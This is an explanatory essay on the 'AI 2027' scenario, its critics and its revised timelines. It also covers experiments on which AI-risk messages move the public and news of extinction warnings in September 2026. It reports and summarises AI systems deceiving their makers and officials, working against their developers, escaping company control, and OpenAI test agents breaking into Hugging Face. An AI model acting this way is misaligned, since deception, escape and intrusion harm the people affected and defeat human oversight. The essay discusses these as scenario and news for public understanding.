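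The safety team can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. By autumn its successor, Agent-4, surpasses people at AI research and seems to be working against its makers. The news leaks, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is close behind.

In the "race" ending, they keep using it. Governments, armies and factories come to depend on superintelligent systems, which deceive the people in charge and kill humanity with a biological weapon in the 2030s. In the "slowdown" ending, the American government pools computing power, brings in outside experts and makes the company slow down, and researchers learn to build systems they can control. As Industriemagazin's *AI 2027* (2026) points out, even this ending leaves a small group of executives and officials in control of a superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors,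 who recommended neither ending, wrote the race ending first and then looked for a more hopeful one that started from roughly the same premises.

### What readers made of it

The scenario reached many people who don't usually read AI forecasts. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) still called it viral a year later. A YouTube version by 80,000 Hours drew millions of views. US vice-president JD Vance seemed to refer to it in a May 2025 interview, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian article.

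News coverage also changed the scenario. Ekko Noticias' *Un experto en IA predijo que la IA acabaría con la humanidad* told Argentine readers that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team is working on Agent-3 that month, and humanity has not been wiped out. In November 2025 the team behind the scenario added a note to its website explaining that 2027 had been its most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, and that its median dates were later. A forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still think the technology will probably arrive later, but few readers will infer this from a title that names only one year.

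### Why detail persuades

A story can show how something might happen, which a probability doesn't. The nurse may doubt that software could kill anyone because she can't see how it would. If someone shows her a possible way, she has good reason to raise her estimate a little.

Detail can also make a prediction more believable for bad reasons. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with professional forecasters. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break following an invasion is less likely than a break with or without one. The invasion made the break easier to picture, and so easier to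 believe.

Suppose a reader of *AI 2027* picks out five steps. AI takes over programming in 2027, China steals a leading model, automated research leads to superintelligence within a year, the superintelligence has goals its makers didn't intend, and nobody stops it in time. The reader finds each step quite convincing and gives it an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

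0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33 per cent

So someone who finds every step plausible should still expect the story as a whole not to happen. The chance of a catastrophe may be higher, because not every step is necessary. If the theft is left out and everything else stays the same, the chance is 41 per cent. (In the scenario, leaving it out would change other things too, because the theft intensifies the race with China and makes it harder to stop.) Kokotajlo and his colleagues also separate some of their own details by how much they affect the outcome. They think it matters little whether AI systems reason in numbers or in some artificial language, but they say the story would be considerably more hopeful if people could still read the reasoning.

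An improbable scenario can be useful to people who have to prepare for many futures. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments treat AI forecasts as defence planners treat a war over Taiwan. Planners prepare for such a war without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would matter enormously. Members of the public rarely read a scenario this way and instead want to know whether it will happen.

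The team has since written a detailed scenario of a future it wants. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence by ten years, which the team presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. The scenario became a popular subject of discussion that summer, according to Kommersant's *На земле только и говорят, что об ИИ* (2026). It offers the kind of detailed hopeful future that the students in Budapest lacked, although it consists largely of treaties and inspections.

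### Objections, and dates that moved both ways

Gary Marcus, a retired professor of neuroscience and a prominent critic of the industry, dismissed *AI 2027* as a work of fiction. It is one, and deliberately so, but that doesn't make its forecasts wrong. A more damaging objection concerned the mathematics behind the dates. In June 2025 a blogger called titotal attacked the model the team had used to forecast when AI would take over programming. Some versions of it assumed that the length of task AI can handle doubles faster and faster. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before. Then infinitely many doublings fit into a little over four years:

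5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

On such a curve, AI can soon handle tasks of any length, almost regardless of how capable it was at the start, so the forecast depends mostly on the curve's assumed shape.

The team replied that the doublings should get easier, because someone who can manage a project for a year needs few new skills to manage one for two. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody had the data to test it. The team also admitted that it had published a curve its model had not produced, and in July 2025 it pushed its median date back by a year and a half. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) concedes that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a task an AI would have to complete before it could automate a programmer's job, or whether any length would be enough.

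Other critics doubted what would happen after that. Malcolm Murray, one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report, thought the scenario underestimated the inertia of the real world. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), calculated that the feedback from better AI to better AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On the simplest reading of his figure, each unit of progress now brings about at most 0.2 of a unit more, and the series soon fades:

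1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25

Naam still expects very fast progress, and he points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

The team's dates first moved later. When it published the scenario, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that can do virtually everything people can do was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's was 2031. By November 2025, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Lifland's 2035 and Larsen's 2033. Newspapers reported that the end of the world had been postponed. Coding agents then improved faster than the team expected, and in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.

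The biggest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They meant a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

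Their main evidence was METR's report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic. They calculated that it implied AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given such a speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November.

The team deserves credit for publishing its revisions, which have moved its forecasts both earlier and later. But Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027 largely because of this one redacted report. Dean Ball, in *Iron Makes Iron* (Hyperdimensional, 2026), mentions colleagues in the industry who thought the report lacked rigour, or that Anthropic's rapid growth in spending on computing power explained the gains. Salvaggio, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*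 (2026), points out that Anthropic had commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), accepts that things are speeding up but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than even. He warns that small changes in how quickly growth accelerates can move the date a long way.

### The record so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts and estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65 per cent as fast as they had predicted. They raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July 2026. A simple average of the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent from the start, but they rejected that more flattering method because they considered it a worse measure.

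| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI fixes 85% of the software bugs in a standard test (SWE-bench Verified) by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that by October |
| Companies sell AI agents as personal assistants in 2025, but few people use them | Correct |
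| The leading company takes in $35 billion in 2026 | Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone |
| China smuggles in banned chips | Reporters traced banned Nvidia chips to at least two Chinese data centres |

The forecast about software bugs was wrong only about timing, since Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models have now more or less saturated the test. The revenue forecast for 2026 was probably too low, judging by the figures in Mowshowitz's *AI #190*. The report about the chips came in November and is summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Outsiders will find it harder to check whether China has begun to merge its AI research into one state project, as it does in the scenario for mid-2026.

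In the story, an AI system becomes able to break out of its company in January 2027. OpenAI's test agents had already broken into other companies by then. Other predictions look much too early. In 2025 the team wrote that if progress kept accelerating, AI might by March 2027 succeed 80 per cent of the time at programming tasks that take a person years. The trend in METR's measurements, described earlier, would have reached eight hours in about October 2026. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, or 250 times as long, so reaching it would take eight more doublings. At 3.6 months each, that would take until early 2029. Kokotajlo now thinks a horizon of one year would be enough to automate programming, rather than the three he used to say, so he could still be right about the automation of programming even if he misses this target by two years.

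In the scenario, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil in late 2026, while people who can manage teams of AI systems do very well. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), that AI was already writing most code and that the number of employed software engineers was still growing. His claim covers engineers of all ages, so junior engineers may be faring worse than the total suggests. Overall, the team has predicted technology and money better than most forecasters. The forecasts that matter most, about what AI systems will want and whether people can control them, are for 2027 and later.

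### Calling it normal

Twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but they think its effects will take decades. Researchers must invent a method, companies must turn it into products, and then people and institutions must learn to use them, change their rules and reorganise their work. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster invention doesn't remove the limits on the others. They expect people to stay in control and to spend more and more of their work controlling AI.

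The tone of the word "normal" doesn't suit this forecast, which is about speed and control. Narayanan compares AI with the industrial revolutions, which puts it near the threshold of Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Ethan Zuckerman's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (Prospect, 2025) accepts most of the argument but objects to "normal" because the word suggests that AI behaves in ways people understand. A few weeks earlier, the chatbot Grok had for a day brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they kept "normal" because they wanted an alternative to the view that AI is an exception to everything.

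The sceptics refuse to write scenarios. When *AI 2027* asks them what 2035 or 2045 will look like, they answer that the question makes sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. Admittedly, nobody in 1800 could have predicted electricity. But the refusal leaves the sceptics' readers with a timetable and no description of the future, and those who want one will have to get it from someone else.

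Their view is hard to test, because they say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. But they did make two testable predictions, that AI would not clearly beat trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They have also said they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself without people. The other team expects this within two to ten years, and argues in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that such self-improvement would make every claim about what AI can't do irrelevant.

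Narayanan has since applied the argument to new evidence. He divides a programmer's work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and taking responsibility for the result, and says that AI has shortened only the second. Mounk asked why AI shouldn't take over the rest within ten years. In a September 2026 note about Anthropic's own figures on automation, Narayanan predicted that people would keep the work that nobody can specify precisely enough to hand over. He acknowledged that AI might soon overcome its weaknesses in creativity and judgment. He also called for regulation of AI research that runs without human oversight, which brings him closer to Kokotajlo on policy than on forecasts.

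The two teams had already agreed in their joint essay that AI would be a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people do, and that it would not be normal if it reached that point within the next decade. They also agreed that AI would probably not be making scientific discoveries by itself in early 2029, which was too cautious if mathematical discoveries count.

### A sober voice and a gentle one

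In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei wrote that people who discuss radical AI futures often use an excessively "sci-fi" tone, with talk of uploaded minds and space travel. He thought this made their claims seem unreal and put most people off, because it brought along a subculture's ideas about what kind of future is desirable. He added that he wasn't questioning whether such technologies were possible.

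So he wrote mainly about disease, poverty and government, in the voice of a careful policy paper, but his forecast was bold. He thought AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and that AI powerful enough to do this could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a description of such AI in which millions of copies of a system more skilled than the best humans work at 10 to 100 times human speed, much like OpenBrain's data centre in the summer of 2027. A reader who finds Amodei sensible and Kokotajlo absurd may be responding to how the two men write. They do disagree about how likely AI development is to end well, and Amodei has since called for slower development himself.

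Sam Altman took a third approach in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that the takeoff had started and humanity was close to building superintelligence, but that so far it was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". People still fell ill, and robots did not yet walk the streets. He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, even as other parts of life became wildly different from anything before. He wrote that people get used to each wonder and soon demand the next. His forecast that 2026 would bring systems capable of new insights has come true, at least in mathematics.

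Altman is probably right that people adapt quickly, but his reassurance depends on how strange the world feels being a good guide to how much it is changing. People can get used to something that is still dangerous. The calm of 2025 also doesn't favour his forecast over Kokotajlo's. In *AI 2027* too, most people have better assistants and worry somewhat about their jobs in 2025 and 2026, while the changes that decide their future take place inside one company.

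## Which messages about AI risk move people: the experiments

Amodei's sober essay and the month-by-month story of *AI 2027* both relied largely on guesses about how readers would respond. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have tested some of these guesses by giving people different messages and recording their answers.

Suppose a campaigner who believes that AI may kill everyone has five minutes with the nurse. He can open with extinction, talk only about her brother's job and teenagers who confide in chatbots, or start with her brother and work up to extinction. Supporters of each approach cite experiments, but the experiments measured different things, and campaigning groups ran several of them.

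### Four ways for a message to work

The nurse might come to think extinction more likely (belief), start to worry about it (concern), tell a pollster that she wants a new law (policy support), or phone her representative to demand one (action). Any of these can happen without the others. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI, so only about one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely put AI among their top issues, hardly more than among voters as a whole.

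Experiments on other subjects have found a similar gap between concern and policy support. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. In the first study, of 1,007 adults, the story was about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to research training. In the second, of 894, it was about a day disrupted by a cyberattack on satellites. Writing a story made the problem feel closer than reading a ready-made one on the same issue did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first study and 0.38 in the second. Support for the related policies rose by only 0.16 standard deviations for science funding, but by 0.54 for satellite security.

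The University of Michigan team had expected a larger effect on satellite policy because the subject is less politically divisive. The second study also included more policy questions, so part of the difference may come from better measurement. If AI becomes a more partisan issue, making its risks feel close may do less to change what people want governments to do.

### Starting with jobs and children

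In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages in an online survey of 1,063 Americans. Two of the four researchers worked at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

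Messages about jobs moved people most, followed by messages about children, while messages about existential risk moved them least. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

A common way to score such answers is to subtract the number of times people chose a message as the worst from the number of times they chose it as the best, and divide by the number of times it appeared. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people chose one as the best 1,200 times and as the worst 500 times, it would score:

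(1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500 = 0.2

Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores average about zero. Some theme has to come last, even if all six would persuade people to contact their representatives, or none would. The test shows that extinction ranked below jobs, but not whether an extinction message works better than no message. It also recorded what people said would make them act, which may differ from what actually does.

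Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, although these weapons could also kill enormous numbers of people. Perhaps the scale of a disaster puts people off less than being unable to picture how it would happen. The foundation's focus groups also gave a reason to doubt the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

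A British trial supports the same conclusion. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, describes the trial as randomised and preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their plan in advance. People raised job loss first without prompting, but it was one of the least effective harms at making them willing to act. Extinction resonated least, yet people who read about AI in warfare became more concerned about extinction than people who read about extinction itself. Anger, but not anxiety, predicted willingness to act.

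The two tests produced similar results for extinction but different results for jobs. Their methods may explain the difference, since someone can pick job loss as the most compelling of four messages and still see it as her own problem to solve. Social Change Lab's funding application, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, had listed the risk that messages that work in a controlled setting would not mobilise anyone outside it.

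Trippenbach and his colleagues want to use public concern about familiar AI harms to win protection against unfamiliar ones. They note that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through three years of warnings, but that news in August 2025 about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot led to a surge in searches about AI and suicide and an increase in those about AI regulation. They argue that a government that responds by requiring safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers will also be better prepared for catastrophe. They admit that the government might only set age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public but do little else.

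People with other aims also campaign on familiar harms. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) summarises experiments on more than a thousand political videos and finds that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. One sample script has AI eliminating 75 per cent of jobs within five years and promises replacement jobs, health care and housing, with corporations and billionaires paying. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, called the report a party messaging document. That criticism is fair insofar as the outcome measured was support for Democrats. A video that wins votes for Democrats may not increase support for testing AI systems, and a campaigner who needs votes from both parties could lose support by copying it.

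### Working up to catastrophe

The research firm Engagious tried to connect the two kinds of harm using dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their moment-to-moment reactions to a script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and in August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script that worked best began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It moved on to AI systems that deceive people and escape control, then to catastrophe, and finally to specific regulations.

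In the first round, the case for worrying about catastrophe rested on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By the second round, more had come out about the OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a sizeable effect and says that what had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible.

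Participants then began to mention *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The new script may have prompted them, because it acknowledged that the risk sounded like a Hollywood film. In Budapest, students had used the same films to describe futures they thought unlikely. Here, a real event seems to have led participants to treat the films as support for the warning.

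The summary gives no sponsor, sample size or scores, so readers can't tell how large "sizeable" was. Engagious also changed several things between rounds, such as replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It doesn't report testing a script that opened with catastrophe, so the tests support its recommended order but don't show that any other order does worse.

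People in the first round supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which may be the most useful result. Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but were more willing to accept particular measures, such as a switch for turning off an AI system in a crisis. If these results are typical, a campaigner who wants only those policies may not need to persuade anyone that AI could end humanity.

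### Saying it outright

In other experiments, researchers told people about the extreme risk and measured how much they believed it. For *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, Georgiadis (2023) asked 500 people how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century, both before and after they saw a news article or video. Videos raised the estimates more than articles did. Georgiadis worked with the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks.

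*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a less formal series of four polls by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. About 570 Americans took part, 500 of them in the main poll. Each participant read one short argument that AI is dangerous, and estimated the chance of extinction or severe loss of human power before and after reading it. A third figure comes from the 2026 Harvard event where Soares presented his book. The table shows the average change in each case.

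| | Georgiadis | AI Impacts (main poll) | Kestin and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | News article or video | One short written argument | Talk and discussion of about an hour |
| People | 500 | 500 | 89 |
| Average change in estimated risk | +6.8 points | +1.3 points | +6.4 points |
| Comparison group | None | Readers of an irrelevant argument | None |

The test with a comparison group found the smallest change, but that may be because it used a short paragraph, which is a much weaker message than a video or an evening with an author. The other results may still be too high. Someone who answers a question, watches a frightening video and then sees the same question again can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Without a comparison group, researchers can't separate the effect of that guess from a real change of mind.

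One of the eleven "arguments" AI Impacts compared was only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. Researchers can evidently learn little about whether a message will change beliefs by asking people how compelling it is. The Seismic Foundation's test relied on a similar judgment.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, though campaigners use it constantly. A reader of the report suggested that it may have reassured participants, because it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at about 5 per cent, while participants had started with a median of 11 per cent and a mean of 24. The most effective arguments described ordinary human processes getting out of control, while those about machines as a new and hostile kind of agent did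 less well.

Arguments about AI risk seemed less persuasive when people also saw objections to them. In the first poll, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 80 polls. In the main poll, which left the objections out, 20 per cent raised their estimates and 15 per cent lowered them. The two polls used different people, and the first was very small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Even so, a message that persuades people only when they hear no objections is unlikely to work for long in public debate.

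The Harvard audience heard objections, and their estimates still rose. Kestin and Soares report that Soares spoke for about 13 minutes and then discussed counterarguments with Kestin for 35. Soares could respond to each objection, whereas AI Impacts' readers saw the objections last. Perhaps the side that speaks last has an advantage, which an experiment could test by changing the order.

The rise in the median estimate at Harvard, from 50 to 70 per cent, overstates how much people's answers changed. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up one range, from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Newcomers, as described earlier, accounted for much of the rise.

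The audience had also chosen to attend, and 93 per cent agreed beforehand that reducing the risk should be a global priority. About 180 people attended, but only 89 could be matched across both surveys. Respondents were asked to assume that nobody outside the companies would do much to slow AI down, which probably raised their estimates.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it, and found little evidence that it does. To check that a text could change people's views in one sitting, they gave another 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from published articles about catastrophic risks, and kept the responses of the 97 who passed a reading test. American and South Korean public bodies funded the work.

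They report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses explain the data. For the view that AI has a good effect on society, the results were about 147,000 times more probable if the packet had changed opinions than if it had not. The change was for the worse. People also lost confidence in safety testing, with a factor of 37. But on whether humans might lose control of AI, the answers were inconclusive, and on whether AI would replace human workers, they favoured no change. The packet made people think worse of AI without clearly changing their belief in the danger most characteristic of it. (The questions about testing and control differed before and after, and everyone got them in the same order, so some of the fall in confidence may come from the questions.)

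### Fear, hope and regulation

Loss of faith in safety testing could be a problem for campaigners who want governments to require it. A dissertation by Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, helps explain why. With funding from Lightspeed Grants, she randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, or no article. One article focused on the danger, another on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

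The frightening article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most. Of its readers, 9 per cent called the risk extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of those who read nothing. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant, so a popular summary of the study was wrong to say that hope works better.

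People were more likely to support regulation if they felt more fear or thought regulation would be effective. The hopeful article persuaded more readers that regulation would work, and readers found it more credible than the frightening one. This suggests that a warning should come with a believable remedy, or readers may conclude that nothing can be done. Both articles slightly increased people's intentions to read more about AI risk and talk about it. Johanna warns that she tested too many things without strong hypotheses, and because she used only one article of each kind, something other than emotional tone may have made the difference.

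An even weaker method is to ask people whether a message changed them. In a pilot study, Wilson gave people a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 per cent said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe, and 56 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Those figures look much better than AI Impacts', but people who have just read a warning may say out of politeness that it worried them.

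None of these experiments measured whether participants took any action. Intending to sign a petition takes much less effort than phoning a representative. A better test would send different messages to large random groups, send nothing to another group, and count the calls each group made. All the experiments about AI also took place before September 2026, when warnings of extinction became front-page news, so messages that were new to participants may be familiar now.

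### Whether extinction stories distract people

Some critics would object to talk of extinction even if it persuaded people, because they fear it distracts from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, takes its title from the principle that worse disasters are worth discussing at lower probabilities.

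In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the critics' claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second in both Britain and the United States. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

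The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce ratings of present harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. That result fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Every group in the third experiment thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

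This is good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' argument, in which a person who starts worrying about extinction stops worrying about bias. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Five headlines are much less exposure than months of news coverage. Rating scales also let people report high concern about every issue, whereas the surveys by Coleman and his colleagues, described earlier, showed how far extinction falls when people must rank it against other issues.

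Critics can also answer that they worry most about officials and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes a critic who thinks people are having second thoughts about letting effective altruism set the agenda for AI regulation. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords has said that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from immediate dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

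This version of the argument is more plausible, because parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money. Survey experiments can't settle it, so researchers would need to follow grants and committee hearings over several years to see whether work on present harms shrank as work on extinction grew. The two causes also compete less over some laws than others. A law requiring independent testing, for example, could catch both biased and dangerous systems.

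For some people, warnings about AI risk may compete mainly with concerns about problems other than AI. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined objections to a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of those who disagreed with the statement, 36 per cent said other priorities were more important, and many of them mentioned climate change.

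### Leaving out the strange part

If messages that open with extinction are the least persuasive, campaigners have a reason to leave it out, even if it is why they became campaigners. Whether it is acceptable to do so is a moral question. The experiments can only show how much less persuasive campaigners might be if they were honest about their concern.

There is a reasonable case for leaving extinction out of the message. Nobody has a duty to tell every listener everything they believe, and a doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may talk about breathlessness before cancer. Harm to children justifies a law to protect them, whatever its supporters think about superintelligence. Talking about extinction can also frighten people who can do little about it. In a comment on an online summary of Georgiadis's study, someone planning a similar campaign did not want to measure success by how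 many people had "a new nightmare to stress them out".

A defender of the study replied that people have a right to know. Learning about the risk had sometimes caused him stress, but he had never regretted it. He knew nobody who wished they hadn't heard about climate change in the nineties, and many who would be furious if someone had deliberately kept it from them. Soares's argument for courage, described earlier, also supports telling people.

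Leaving out catastrophic risk can also lead to the wrong law. If the campaigner speaks only about children, the government might respond with strict age limits for chatbots. In *AI 2027*, the most dangerous systems do research inside a company and never talk to teenagers, so age limits would not address the danger that worries him. He would then have to go back to the same voters with a different reason, and they might wonder why he had not mentioned it before. Trippenbach and his colleagues have at least published their strategy, including their hope that concern about jobs and children will lead to protection against catastrophe.

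Messages that lead with extinction can also mislead people. AI Impacts' first poll suggests that campaigners are more persuasive when they leave out the counterarguments, but listeners who never hear those may feel as misled as listeners who never hear about extinction. Campaigners can exaggerate familiar harms too, as in the script in which 75 per cent of jobs disappear within five years.

How much the campaigner has to tell the nurse about extinction depends on what he is asking her to support. If he wants her to sign a petition about chatbots and children, he doesn't have to bring it up yet, provided he answers truthfully if she asks what worries him most. If he wants her to support a worldwide halt to AI development, which might delay cures for her own patients, she should hear about extinction before she signs, because fear of it is a large part of the case. He can still begin with her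 brother's job, then admit that the rest sounds like a film, as in Engagious's second script, and tell her what happened at Hugging Face.

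## September 2026: extinction becomes mainstream news

Extinction was usually the least persuasive theme in tests of messages about AI risk. Yet it was an extinction warning, one no campaign had tested, that put AI risk on front pages. The warning came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text.

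### From a resignation to a "hoax"

On the evening of 8 September, Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End* quotes him as writing that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who spoke soberly to the press admitted their fear in private. He told CNN that current models could do a lot of damage by hacking but were not intelligent enough to cause extinction, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He feared a future intelligence explosion that people could not supervise.

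Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, though he called the risk from current models low. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert had given AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Hubinger's estimate was more than three times as high, for a much shorter period.

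On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in 2023 he had seen little sense in a slowdown, because models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He now thought that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on safety. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reports that he worried a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* quotes him as writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

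Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him within hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the "details need working through". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories, which rarely agree, all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

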